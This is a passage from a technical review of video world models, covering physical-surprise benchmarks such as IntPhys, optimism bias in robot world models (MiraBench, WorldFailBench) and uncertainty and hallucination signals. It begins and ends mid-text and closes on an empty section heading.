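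V-JEPA 2 can also learn to predict the ball in the box. After 3,000 training steps on synthetic boxes, ViT-H predicted it in 100% of test scenes and was still correct on both controls. However, the training and test scenes came from the same renderer, and the model also learned to predict a hidden moving ball by default. When later frames showed that the strip was empty, it still predicted one in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

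### Does a larger error mean surprise?

The IntPhys scores of these retrained models raise doubts about what the benchmark measures. With a fixed context of two frames, the original ViT-H scored 84.2%, and training on boxes raised this to 93.3%. Xie and Alanwar also trained ViT-H on scenes in which every object jumped to a random position in each frame, and its score still rose to 88.7%. No object in those videos persists from one frame to the next, so this second gain probably comes from practice with simple rendered scenes rather than a better understanding of hidden objects.

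After ViT-H was trained on the jumping objects, its prediction contained a hidden stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes. This test, too, therefore can't fully separate an understanding of object permanence from familiarity with the renderer.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether impossible events cause larger errors. They rendered 256 scenes in which a ball falls towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap under the ball. In each scene, the ball either stops at the height of the platform or falls further. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 frames and predicted the encoding of the other 36.

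| | Ball stops | Ball falls further | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, larger error | Impossible, smaller error | −0.0067 |
| Gap | Impossible, larger error | Possible, smaller error | +0.0069 |

The model's error was larger on average when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If the benchmark had contained only the scenes with a gap, it would have looked as if the model had learned that a ball needs support.

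Both endings of a scene share the same first 12 frames, so the model's prediction is the same for both. That prediction was farther from the encoding of a stopped ball than from the encoding of the other ending. A rule such as "falling things keep falling" would produce this result, but the encoding of a stopped ball might also be harder to predict for some unrelated reason. Hristov and colleagues did not identify the cause.

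They also looked for an error threshold that would separate possible from impossible videos. The threshold that worked best on 24 other scenes was 53.9% accurate on the new ones. It wrongly classified about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every video in which a ball came to rest on the solid platform.

Other changes that had nothing to do with physics also affected the error:

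- **Stillness.** Repeating a single frame leaves no motion to predict, yet it raised V-JEPA 2's average error on 192 simulated videos of interacting objects. On average, about 84% of a video's segments had an error no higher than that of their still versions. In this scoring method the encoder processes the target frames too, so the result may not carry over to a strict forecast.
- **Colour.** Shifting all colours throughout a clip lowered the error slightly. In two world models that predict the effect of pushing a block, a colour change raised the error much more than a wrong action did. The increases were 0.050 and 0.003 in one model, and 0.017 and 0.003 in the other.

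The location of the error also matters. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible in pairs of possible and impossible videos. They then compared the errors on the two videos using a global score for the whole predicted video and a local score for only the marked regions. In one IntPhys example, three V-JEPA models had a larger error at the location of the violation for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect that the possible video contained a moving object that the impossible one lacked, but they haven't tested this.

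They compared the usual global score with the local score, which is measured at the violation itself. The test used 150 pairs and a small V-JEPA model trained on videos from children's head cameras. Both scores were right on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. Only the local score was right on 24 pairs, and only the global score on 19, so the two scores disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. Of the 66 pairs that the model passed by the global score, it therefore failed at the violation itself on 19 (about 29%).

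That model was at an early stage of training and did no better than chance by either measure, so the disagreements between its two scores may be mostly noise. By the end of training, the scores agreed on about 89% of pairs. The results are more concerning for a similar model trained on other children's videos, whose accuracy on tests of continuous motion was about 80% by the global score but 54% at the violation. On the same tests, a much larger V-JEPA had an accuracy of about 68% by the global score and 73% at the violation.

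None of this invalidates the 98% that Garrido and colleagues measured for V-JEPA on IntPhys. The benchmark's videos come in sets of four, made up of two pairs, and an ending that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. A model whose error is always larger for a ball that stops would pass one pair and fail the other, scoring 50%. V-JEPA's errors must therefore depend on the combination of scene and ending. However, the high score does not establish that the model maintains a representation of the hidden object, or that a large error on a single video means that something impossible has happened.

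### Is watching enough?

Su and colleagues argue in a 2025 opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, that video alone may not be enough to teach a model intuitive physics. According to Xu and Cai, Su's team trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a collection of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. The model did poorly on IntPhys 2, which suggests that training on video resembling a child's experience isn't enough by itself.

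The experiment is weak evidence about video in general because the model was small and trained only briefly. It processed about 467,000 clips, while the larger V-JEPA in Xu and Cai's comparison processed almost 600 times as many. The better argument for Su and colleagues' position is that V-JEPA 2 also did poorly on IntPhys 2, despite its far larger training set.

A model can do well on the simpler IntPhys after training on a modest amount of video. Garrido and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, repeated until the total came to 30 years, and it scored over 70% on every property. A model trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, stayed near chance, so the content of the videos matters as well as the amount.

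Garrido and colleagues also consider whether a model has to act on objects to learn how they interact. V-JEPA is trained only on video, so it can't try different actions from the same starting point, as a robot can.

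## Why do robot world models predict success for actions that fail?

One likely reason is that robot recordings contain few failures, so a model that predicts success whatever the robot does will usually be right on them. Researchers call the tendency to predict success for failing actions optimism bias. Two benchmarks from 2026 show that robot world models often misjudge failures, but it is less clear how often this happens because a model ignores the action and how often because it misjudges what happens when a hand touches an object.

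### How a generated video replaces a real attempt

Testing a policy on a real robot ties up hardware, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. With a world model, developers can run some of these attempts as generated video. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, use a world model called Prophet to train policies in this way:

1. The policy receives an instruction and a camera image, and outputs a short series of movements.
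2. Prophet generates the clip that should follow from these movements.
3. The last frame of the clip becomes the policy's next camera image, and the loop repeats until the attempt ends.
4. A separate model that can interpret video scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

If Prophet predicted success for a grasp that would fail in reality, the last step would reward that grasp. When developers use a world model to evaluate a policy, the same error makes the policy look more reliable than it is.

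### Why recorded attempts mostly succeed

Robot policies learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, so their datasets consist largely of successes, the behavior robots should copy. World models often train on the same recordings. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MIRABENCH* that failures in these datasets are rare, filtered out or missing altogether.

They suggest that a model trained on such data combines two factors:

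$$p(v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o) \cdot p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a)$$

Here $o$ is the starting image, $a$ is the actions and $v$ is the generated video. The first factor describes what usually happens in such a scene, and the second describes the influence of the actions.

Suppose the starting image alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and a clumsy action divides those odds by 5. Success is then still 19/5 = 3.8 times as likely as failure, so the model generates it 79% of the time. This model uses the action, but not enough. If the odds were divided by the same number for every action, the model would be ignoring the action, like the predictor in the proof by Xu, Hu and colleagues.

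The formula is a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues did not estimate the two factors for any real model.

### Actions altered to fail

MiraBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, takes recorded tasks such as putting an apple in a crate. It keeps the starting image and alters the robot's commands in one of six ways:

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
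| Weak grip | Halves the left-hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Premature release | Cuts the left-hand commands to 2% between 40% and 80% of the way through | The object falls on the way |
| Early opening | Runs the left-hand commands a quarter of the episode too early | The hand opens before it arrives |
| Tremor | Shakes both arms during contact | No stable grasp |
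| Tilted wrist | Turns both wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46°) | The hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
| Overshoot | Scales the left-arm commands by 1.3 during the approach | The hand misses the object |

Each of the nine tasks gets the weak grip, the premature release and one of the other four.

The benchmark covers 12 model configurations, six that take the commands as numbers and six that take a text description. For the text models, a weak grip is written as an instruction to pick up the apple with only 0.1 newton of force.

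Yang and colleagues state that every alteration guarantees failure under correct physics, but they report no test of the altered commands on a robot or in a simulator. A hand that closes only halfway might still hold a large object. Some of the text descriptions are also ambiguous. In the overshoot version, the hand goes past the object "before correcting its position to grasp it", and the tilted-wrist version describes the robot moving the apple to place it in the crate. A model that generates a success from these descriptions may be following them.

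### What the bias score measures

The formal definition of optimism bias in MiraBench is the probability that the generated video shows success, given that the action would really fail. The automated test measures something slightly different:

1. The world model generates one video from the ordinary action and one from the altered action.
2. The test takes seven frames from the last fifth of each video and puts matching frames side by side.
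3. InternVL3-78B, a model that interprets images and text, judges whether the two frames show the same situation. For most models, it looks only at the place and state of the object.
4. If at least four of the seven frame pairs are the same, the test counts the model as biased in this case.

The test therefore checks whether the alteration changed the outcome, not whether the outcome was a success. If the apple stays on the table in both videos, the pair counts as biased even though neither video shows a success.

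The table compares how often each model completed tasks with ordinary actions and how often the test found no bias.

| Model | Input | Tasks completed | No bias found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68% | 17.5% |
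| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 92% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 46.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

"2B" and "14B" stand for 2 and 14 billion parameters, and "GR1" marks models with extra training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot. For Cosmos-GR1 2B, another table in the paper gives a completion rate of 40% instead of 68%.

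Extra training on GR-1 recordings raised the smaller DreamDojo's completion rate from 14% to 92%, but its share of cases without bias fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly on successes teaches a model to carry out tasks without teaching it how they fail. That's plausible, but random distortions could also explain the drop. Before the extra training, the model often distorted objects, scoring 21.3 out of 100 for keeping them consistent. Such distortions can make two videos look different even if the action has no effect on the prediction, so the original 48.7% may be too high.

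The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo shows the opposite problem. It completed only 18% of tasks with ordinary actions, yet the test found bias in 87.2% of cases. In many of these cases, both videos probably showed a failure. The model may have ignored the change in actions, but it is very unlikely to have predicted success every time.

The scores are also imprecise. All but one are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model. With so few cases, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the difference between 12.8% and 15.4% is one case. The automated judge agreed with human labels in 87.8% of cases overall, but for Happy Horse it found only a third of the cases that people labeled biased, so this model's 56.4% is probably too high.

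### What human annotators found

For each video made from an altered action, human annotators separately judged whether the alteration had changed the prediction enough and whether the video still showed success.

| Model | Videos | Too little difference | False success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 30 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Happy Horse | 29 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | 29 | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The last column is MiraBench's best evidence of optimism bias because it comes from annotators who looked for success. It also shows that ignoring an action and falsely predicting success are different errors, since in at least 7 of DreamDojo's 30 videos the alteration made too little difference but the annotator found no false success.

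Wan 2.1's reported bias rate of 3.4% can't be right if it includes mild cases, as the paper says it does. A breakdown by alteration puts the model's rate at 20% for weak grips and 30% for premature releases. These two alterations make up about two thirds of the cases, so the overall rate should be at least about 17%. An earlier table gives different bias rates again, including 50% for Wan 2.1 and 23.3% for DreamDojo 2B, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

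A model can also have a low rate of false success predictions because it is weak. In one of Wan 2.1's videos, the robot failed even with the ordinary action, so the model had no predicted success to repeat for the altered action.

### The milk carton

In one example, the text prompt given to Wan 2.2 described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton from a plate, as happened in the recorded attempt. The model nevertheless generated a video in which the robot lifts the carton cleanly. The carton kept its shape and appearance in all 16 frames that the automated judge checked, so the video would have passed a test of visual quality.

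Yang and colleagues attribute the error to a bias toward predicting success, learned from training on mostly successful manipulations. But they also state that the Wan models weren't trained on robot manipulation data, so robot demonstrations can't be the source. Ordinary videos of people picking things up could have the same effect, since most such attempts succeed.

Another possibility is that the model gave too little weight to the word "failed" at the end of the instruction. This could be tested by describing the failure as a visible event, such as the hand slipping off and the carton staying on the plate. If the model then generated the failure correctly, the original wording would be the more likely cause.

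### Matching the success rate but not the failures

MiraBench uses failures that researchers designed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, instead examined the mistakes that robot policies make on their own. They ran each policy from corresponding starting conditions in a reference environment (a simulator or a real robot) and in a world model. The main experiment used RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 attempts per task and policy. They tested seven world models and compared three aspects of failure:

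- **Type.** In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong object or the wrong order of steps. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step and gets it wrong, for example by dropping the object.
- **Stage.** This is the earliest step at which the attempt decisively fails, such as grasping or placing.
- **Trigger.** This is a small change in an object's position, orientation or size that makes a policy much less reliable.

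A success rate doesn't show why attempts failed. Suppose a policy fails 20 of 50 attempts in both the reference environment and the world model. In the reference environment, it drops the object 15 times and chooses the wrong object 5 times. In the world model, it drops the object 5 times and chooses the wrong one 15 times. The success rate is 60% in both, but a developer who relied on the world model would try to fix how the policy chooses objects instead of how it grips them.

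The benchmark measures this difference with the type frequency error, the average gap between the two environments in how often each type occurs:

$$\text{TFE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\left|\frac{15}{50}-\frac{5}{50}\right| + \left|\frac{5}{50}-\frac{15}{50}\right|\right) = 0.2$$

The seven world models had average errors between 0.159 and 0.335. Repeating the attempts in the simulator gave an error of 0.061, so chance explains only a small part of the models' errors.

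None of the models came close to reproducing the policies' success rates either. For the best one, DW05, the correlation between success rates in the two environments was 0.597, compared with 0.942 for repeated simulator runs. For the stage of failure, the correlations were 0.052 and 0.903. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out overestimated success rates, since a model that added 30 percentage points to every policy's success rate would also have a correlation of 1.

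In one task that shows how far the stages can shift, a policy called FastWAM controls a robot that has to arrange three blocks by size.

| | Fails at grasping the small block | Fails at placing a block | Fails at any named stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 66% | 16% | 88% |
| DreamDojo | 6% | 46% | 76% |

The total failure rates differ by 12 percentage points, but the main point of failure moves from grasping to placing. Perhaps DreamDojo generates successful grasps too often, so the attempt continues and fails later. It would then overestimate success at one step, even though the whole attempt still fails. But the policy chooses its actions from the generated frames, so oddities in those frames could also have changed its actions.

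Zhang, Tang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate had differed by at least 30 percentage points in an initial scan. In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that the success rate would increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

Across all pairs and models, 95.2% of the predicted differences were too small. This shows that the models are poor at finding the conditions under which a policy stops working, but not necessarily that they were optimistic. A model that predicts failure in both scenes also underestimates the difference, and so does one that guesses, because the pairs were chosen for their large real differences.

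### Does the model ignore the action or misjudge the contact?

A false success can arise in two ways. The model may ignore the command and predict the usual outcome, or it may register the command but fail to work out what contact between hand and object will do. Suppose the robot opens its hand while carrying an apple to a crate:

| | Hand in the generated video | Apple in the generated video |
|---|---|---|
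| The model ignores the command | Stays closed | Reaches the crate |
| The model misjudges the contact | Opens | Reaches the crate anyway |
| The model is right | Opens | Falls |

MiraBench's standard test covers only the object, so it gives the two errors the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to score the hand and the object separately.

Prophet's developers propose a measure that could help with the hand. They calculate optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves from one frame to the next, for a real and a generated video of the same actions. The end-point error is the average difference between the two:

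$$\text{EPE}_t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x}\left\|u_t(x) - \hat{u}_t(x)\right\|_2$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the picture in pixels, and $u_t(x)$ and $\hat{u}_t(x)$ are the real and generated movements at pixel $x$. A second measure compares the direction of movement, but only at pixels that move in both videos. If the real apple falls while the generated one hangs still, the second measure skips the apple. The end-point error includes it, but a small apple has little effect on an average over the whole picture. Researchers would therefore need to apply the measure to the hand and the apple separately, and they would need a real video of the failing action.

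MiraBench provides some indirect evidence that both the smaller and larger DreamDojo models use some parts of their commands. If they ignored the commands completely, every alteration should have about equally little effect. But annotators found too little difference in all of the smaller model's videos with a weak grip, a premature release or a tremor, and in none of those with a tilted wrist. For the larger model, the share was 40% for tilted wrists and between 73% and 93% for the other alterations tested.

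A tilted wrist visibly changes the robot's pose, whereas a weak grip changes little in the picture until the object slips. The difference in their results would fit a model that can draw the commanded pose but can't predict its effect on the object. The tremor doesn't fit this explanation, though, because it is also visible and the models mostly failed to reflect it. Some of these percentages come from very few videos.

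Another comparison uses the larger Cosmos-GR1 model, which can take either commands or text. The test found no bias in 15.4% of cases with commands and 30.8% with text. The text often names the failure, so the model has less to infer. If the model had ignored its input, the form of the input shouldn't have mattered. But with about 39 cases each, the difference is only about six videos.

DreamDojo predicts physics poorly. Annotators noted that the object floated or did not accelerate properly in 60% of 90 videos of falling objects. In a separate set of 30 videos, 69% of those rated showed solid objects clearly passing through each other. These errors occurred without any alteration designed to cause a failure, so a model that followed every command could still predict the wrong outcome.

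Poor physics alone shouldn't bias a model towards predicting success, however. A model that misjudges contact should sometimes predict that the robot will drop an object that it actually holds firmly. Annotators did find many unexpected failures in 210 DreamDojo videos generated from ordinary actions. The robot completed the task in only 30.5% of the videos, and in about two thirds of the failures it did nothing effective.

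The most useful measurement would therefore include actions that succeed in reality and actions that fail, from the same starting scenes. A model biased toward predicting success would make errors mainly on the failing actions, while one that predicts physics poorly would make errors on both. A model that ignored the action would predict the same outcome whether the action succeeds or fails.

### Evidence that generated failures can be useful

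The results with Prophet suggest that a world model can simulate failures realistically enough to train a policy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that training inside Prophet raised policies' success by 5–17% on public benchmarks and by 24–30% on real robots.

These gains would be hard to explain if Prophet always generated successes. The training method compares a group of generated attempts and gives attempt $i$ an advantage of roughly

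$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. The policy learns to repeat actions with a positive advantage. If every attempt in a group succeeded and received the same score, $r_i - \text{mean}(r)$ would be 0 for all of them and the policy would learn nothing from that group. Since the policies also improved on real robots, the differences in score probably had some connection to real success.

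This is only indirect evidence about failures. A policy can improve even if the model gets many failures wrong, as long as better actions receive higher scores on average. Prophet also learned from large, varied robot datasets before its developers adapted it to new settings with a few examples. Its results therefore don't show that a model can learn to predict realistic failures from successful demonstrations alone.

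Selected videos of realistic failures would be even weaker evidence, because a model can be right in one case and wrong in another. Happy Horse generated a clear failure for one altered action in MiraBench, but for another it generated a success that annotators couldn't distinguish from its prediction for the ordinary action. Either video alone would be misleading, because the model showed false success in 37.9% of the cases annotators examined.

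## Why are wrong predictions confident, and can the model's own signals expose them?

A model that has learned a shortcut applies the same rule every time, so its predictions can be sharp and consistent even in scenes where the rule fails. Researchers have found internal signals that identify many wrong predictions, especially in scenes that look unfamiliar. It is less clear whether these signals also expose a shortcut in a familiar-looking scene, because existing tests don't isolate that case.

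### Sharp frames and matching samples

A network that minimises squared error blurs together the futures it can't tell apart, as with the half-transparent ball on both sides of a screen. A sharp frame therefore suggests that the training videos left little doubt about the outcome. When the predicted frame shows a clean empty space in place of the green wall, the network has in effect predicted with certainty that the wall has gone.

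The sharpness of a predicted frame doesn't measure the probability that it is correct. A half-transparent wall in a predicted frame may reflect uncertainty, but it may also be a correct picture of a wall that is halfway through fading. The training method can also produce sharpness. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained a frame predictor together with a second network trained to tell real continuations of a video from generated ones. If a video has two equally likely continuations, the second network can easily reject their average but not either continuation. The predictor can therefore learn to output one sharp future that has only a 50% chance of being right.

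Diffusion and flow models, which both turn noise into video in small steps, generate sharp samples even when many futures are possible. For these models, confidence means agreement between samples. For example, if a ball could come out on the left or the right, the model is confident when it comes out on the left in all ten samples and uncertain when the samples split five and five. Researchers have to compare this confidence with real outcomes to find out whether it is justified. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be right.

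V-JEPA outputs a single encoding for a given input, so it has no samples to compare.

### Why every sample can show the same vanished wall

Suppose a diffusion model has learned that the green wall disappears at frame 6, but in a new episode the key doesn't reach the lock until frame 9. Different starting noise may change small details of the picture, but every sample removes the wall at frame 6, so drawing more samples wouldn't reveal any more disagreement.

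Varying the timing slightly in training would help only a little. If the wall had disappeared at frame 5, 6 or 7, as in the wall example, samples from a model that relied on timing would disagree at frames 5 and 6. From frame 7 on, they would all show an empty space where the wall still stands.

A standard formula shows what the samples leave out. Let $y$ be 1 if the predicted wall is standing and 0 if it is gone, and let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of one of several trained networks. The total variance of the prediction is

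$$\text{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\text{Var}(y \mid \theta)\right] + \text{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\right).$$

The first term is the average spread among the samples of a single network, and the second is the disagreement between networks. Suppose seven of ten networks remove the wall at frame 6 and three wait for the key. Each network's samples agree with one another, so the first term is 0, and sampling only one network would show no uncertainty. The second term is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

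Training several networks helps only if they learn different rules. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, independently trained networks all relied on the same simple cue, so both terms would be close to 0.

Repeated samples from a language model can all give the same wrong answer, so checking whether they disagree misses many errors. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that samples from a single model often agreed on the same incorrect program, and that combining different models substantially reduced this false agreement. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examined systems that look up information before answering questions. With five samples per question, disagreement could reveal at most 16% to 58% of the wrong answers, depending on the setup, because the samples for the rest all gave the same answer. With 20 samples, 68% of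 the errors in one setup still showed no disagreement. The percentages for video models may be quite different, but disagreement will still miss any error that all the samples share.

### Uncertainty scores for video models

The first method for estimating a video model's uncertainty, according to its developers, relies on the spread of samples. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, call it S-QUBED. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of a text prompt, and a video generator makes ten videos from each. If the detailed prompts differ widely, the original was vague. If videos made from the same detailed prompt differ, S-QUBED attributes the difference to a lack of knowledge. It adds the two kinds of uncertainty:

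$$h(V \mid \ell) = h(V \mid Z) + h(Z \mid \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ is the detailed prompt, $V$ is the video and $h$ is entropy, a measure of spread. Strictly, the right-hand side is the entropy of the detailed prompt and the video together, so if two detailed prompts led to the same video, the sum would include uncertainty that the video doesn't have.

Videos with higher uncertainty scores tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation was statistically significant at the 99% level on the Panda-70M dataset, but only at the 89.9% level on VidGen-1M. Mei and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, but a rank correlation shows only that higher scores tend to go with larger errors, not that a particular score corresponds to a particular chance of being wrong. They also chose their accuracy measure from four candidates because it was the only one significantly linked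 to uncertainty in a trial on ten prompts.

In the S-QUBED paper's opening example, the prompt asks for a video of a man named Jeff Einstein on a beach, and the generator shows Albert Einstein. If the surname produces Albert Einstein in every sample, the samples vary little and S-QUBED would give this error a low score.

The same research group also tried training a network to estimate the accuracy of each part of a video. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, introduced this method as C3. A small network reads the internal activations of a robot video model. For each small piece of the compressed video, it outputs the probability $q$ that the generated piece lies within a chosen distance of the real one. During training the real video is available, so the correct label $y$ is 1 if the piece is close enough and 0 otherwise. One version uses the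 loss $(q-y)^2$. If 70% of similar pieces are close enough, the expected loss is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The loss therefore favours probabilities that match the actual frequencies.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the predictions into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

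$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $B_m$ is a group and $n$ is the total number of predictions. On DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings, the average gap was 0.073 and the largest gap in any group was 0.174. C3 did nearly as well on 50 recordings with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper appearance. There the gaps were 0.100 and 0.171.

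C3 can have a small calibration error and still be unable to tell which pieces are wrong. If 80% of all pieces are accurate, a network that always outputs 0.8 has a calibration error of 0 but can't identify the other 20%. The correlation between confidence and error is more informative, and it was fairly weak, at −0.373 for the version with one fixed distance and −0.172 for the version that lets the user choose the distance. That second version had a correlation of −0.149 on DROID. In a separate comparison, the spread among several videos from the same model tracked the error slightly better than C3 did (0.42 compared with 0.36 in absolute value), but measuring it requires generating all of those videos.

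C3 marked some obvious errors as uncertain, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper. A shortcut is likely to be harder to detect because its predictions are accurate on the training videos. If the wall always disappears at frame 6, the pieces that show empty space from then on are always labelled as correct, and the network learns to be confident about them. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that C3's theoretical calibration guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

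### Three ways a world model can hallucinate

Hallucination is easier to study when researchers control the training data and can check any prediction in a simulator. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) therefore built a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

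Hansen and Wang's model compresses frames with an autoencoder, then uses a flow model to predict the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the action. They distinguish three failures, each tied to a different part of this process.

In a perceptual hallucination, the autoencoder misrepresents the scene before the model predicts anything. For example, it may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze. Kang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their ball videos, suggesting that a model falls back on the closest familiar case.

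In the second failure, the model ignores the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between examples and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the action as ignored.

In the third failure, the predicted scene diverges from the real one during a rollout. In their example, a player scores in Pong and the ball jumps back into play, which the game's rules don't allow. But their automatic test for divergence counts any rollout that is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame, so a slow drift in the picture can also count.

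### The three warning signals

All three signals come from the model itself and need no labelled errors:

1. **Round-trip residual.** The decoder turns the predicted compressed frame $\hat{z}$ into a picture, and the encoder compresses it again. The signal is the distance between the two compressed versions, $u_r = \|\hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z}))\|$. A strange picture that the autoencoder can't represent well gives a large value.
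2. **Flow instability.** The flow model improves its estimate of the next frame in several steps. This signal measures how much the estimate still changes in the second half of these steps.
3. **Variation between seeds.** The model makes several predictions from the same past and action but with different starting noise. This signal measures how much they differ.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the prediction is right. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the average amount of motion in the task.

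On about 9,000 held-out clips from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout accuracy, meaning that larger signals went with less accurate rollouts. Hansen and Wang also used AUROC to test how well each signal separates tasks that show a failure from tasks that don't. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, and guessing gives 0.5.

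| Signal | Action ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion predicts divergence almost as well as the three signals, and slightly better than the round-trip residual. This is probably because of how the test defines divergence. When hardly anything moves, repeating the last frame is almost perfect, and a model can easily do worse. Dividing by motion also makes the signals larger in still scenes. Part of the signals' success, including the 0.80 correlation, may therefore reflect how much moves in a task rather than how well the model predicts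 it. The signals have a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions.

### Is hallucination a matter of coverage?

Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures arise mainly because the training data contain too few examples of some situations and actions. In their maps of four tasks, the round-trip residual is highest where the data are sparse, especially at the edges of the area that agents visited in training.

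However, the number of training frames for a task barely predicts failure. That doesn't refute their argument, because a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little. The distance to nearest neighbours measures coverage better, and it predicts ignored actions about as well as motion does.

Changing the data gives more direct evidence. Each task contributed 260 episodes, but episodes lasted from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with each task sampled equally often, which raised the share of the 20 smallest tasks to about 10%. Training both parts of the model this way increased rollout accuracy by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error.

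Some of this gain could come from the extra training, but how often the model trains on each task evidently matters too. In one comparison, both versions used an autoencoder trained on evenly sampled tasks, and both gave the prediction network the same number of extra steps. Sampling tasks evenly for the prediction network as well raised accuracy by 0.88 decibels and made the model clearly more sensitive to the action, whereas ordinary sampling raised accuracy by 0.42 decibels and hardly changed the sensitivity.

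Even sampling doesn't add any new situations, though, so it can't penalise a shortcut that fits every existing video of a task.

### Fifty new recordings per task

Hansen and Wang then collected new data for the ten tasks the model had not trained on. They recorded 50 episodes per task from each of several sources and trained the model further on each set. In the curiosity method, the world model simulates possible action sequences and the agent carries out the one with the highest predicted round-trip residual. This produces recordings of situations the model is likely to get wrong.

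A planner used each model to choose actions in the simulator, as a test of how useful the model was. Scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and random actions scored 0.118.

| New recordings | Accuracy compared with repeating the last frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
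| Expert policies | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| People playing | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

The curiosity method came fairly close to the experts and people without any examples of how to do the tasks. But the scores are averages over only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The combined set also contained more recordings than any single source.

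Better video prediction did not always lead to better planning. Training on recordings of an agent doing nothing improved the predicted frames by about 13 decibels, but the task score fell from 0.276 to 0.163, possibly because the recordings contain no information about what actions do. The task score also doesn't measure the world model alone, because the planner starts its search from the suggestions of a policy that imitates recorded actions. If that policy was trained on the new recordings too, it would have learned to do nothing.

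Most of the improvement in the predicted frames came from training the autoencoder. When Hansen and Wang trained only the prediction network on the recordings of random actions, its rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Training the autoencoder as well made them 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame. An autoencoder from the video generator Wan 2.1, which had trained on far more data, could already reconstruct the new scenes accurately. These results support the coverage explanation for perceptual hallucinations, but failing to reconstruct a new scene is a different problem from reconstructing it well and predicting the wrong event.

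### Familiar parts in a new combination

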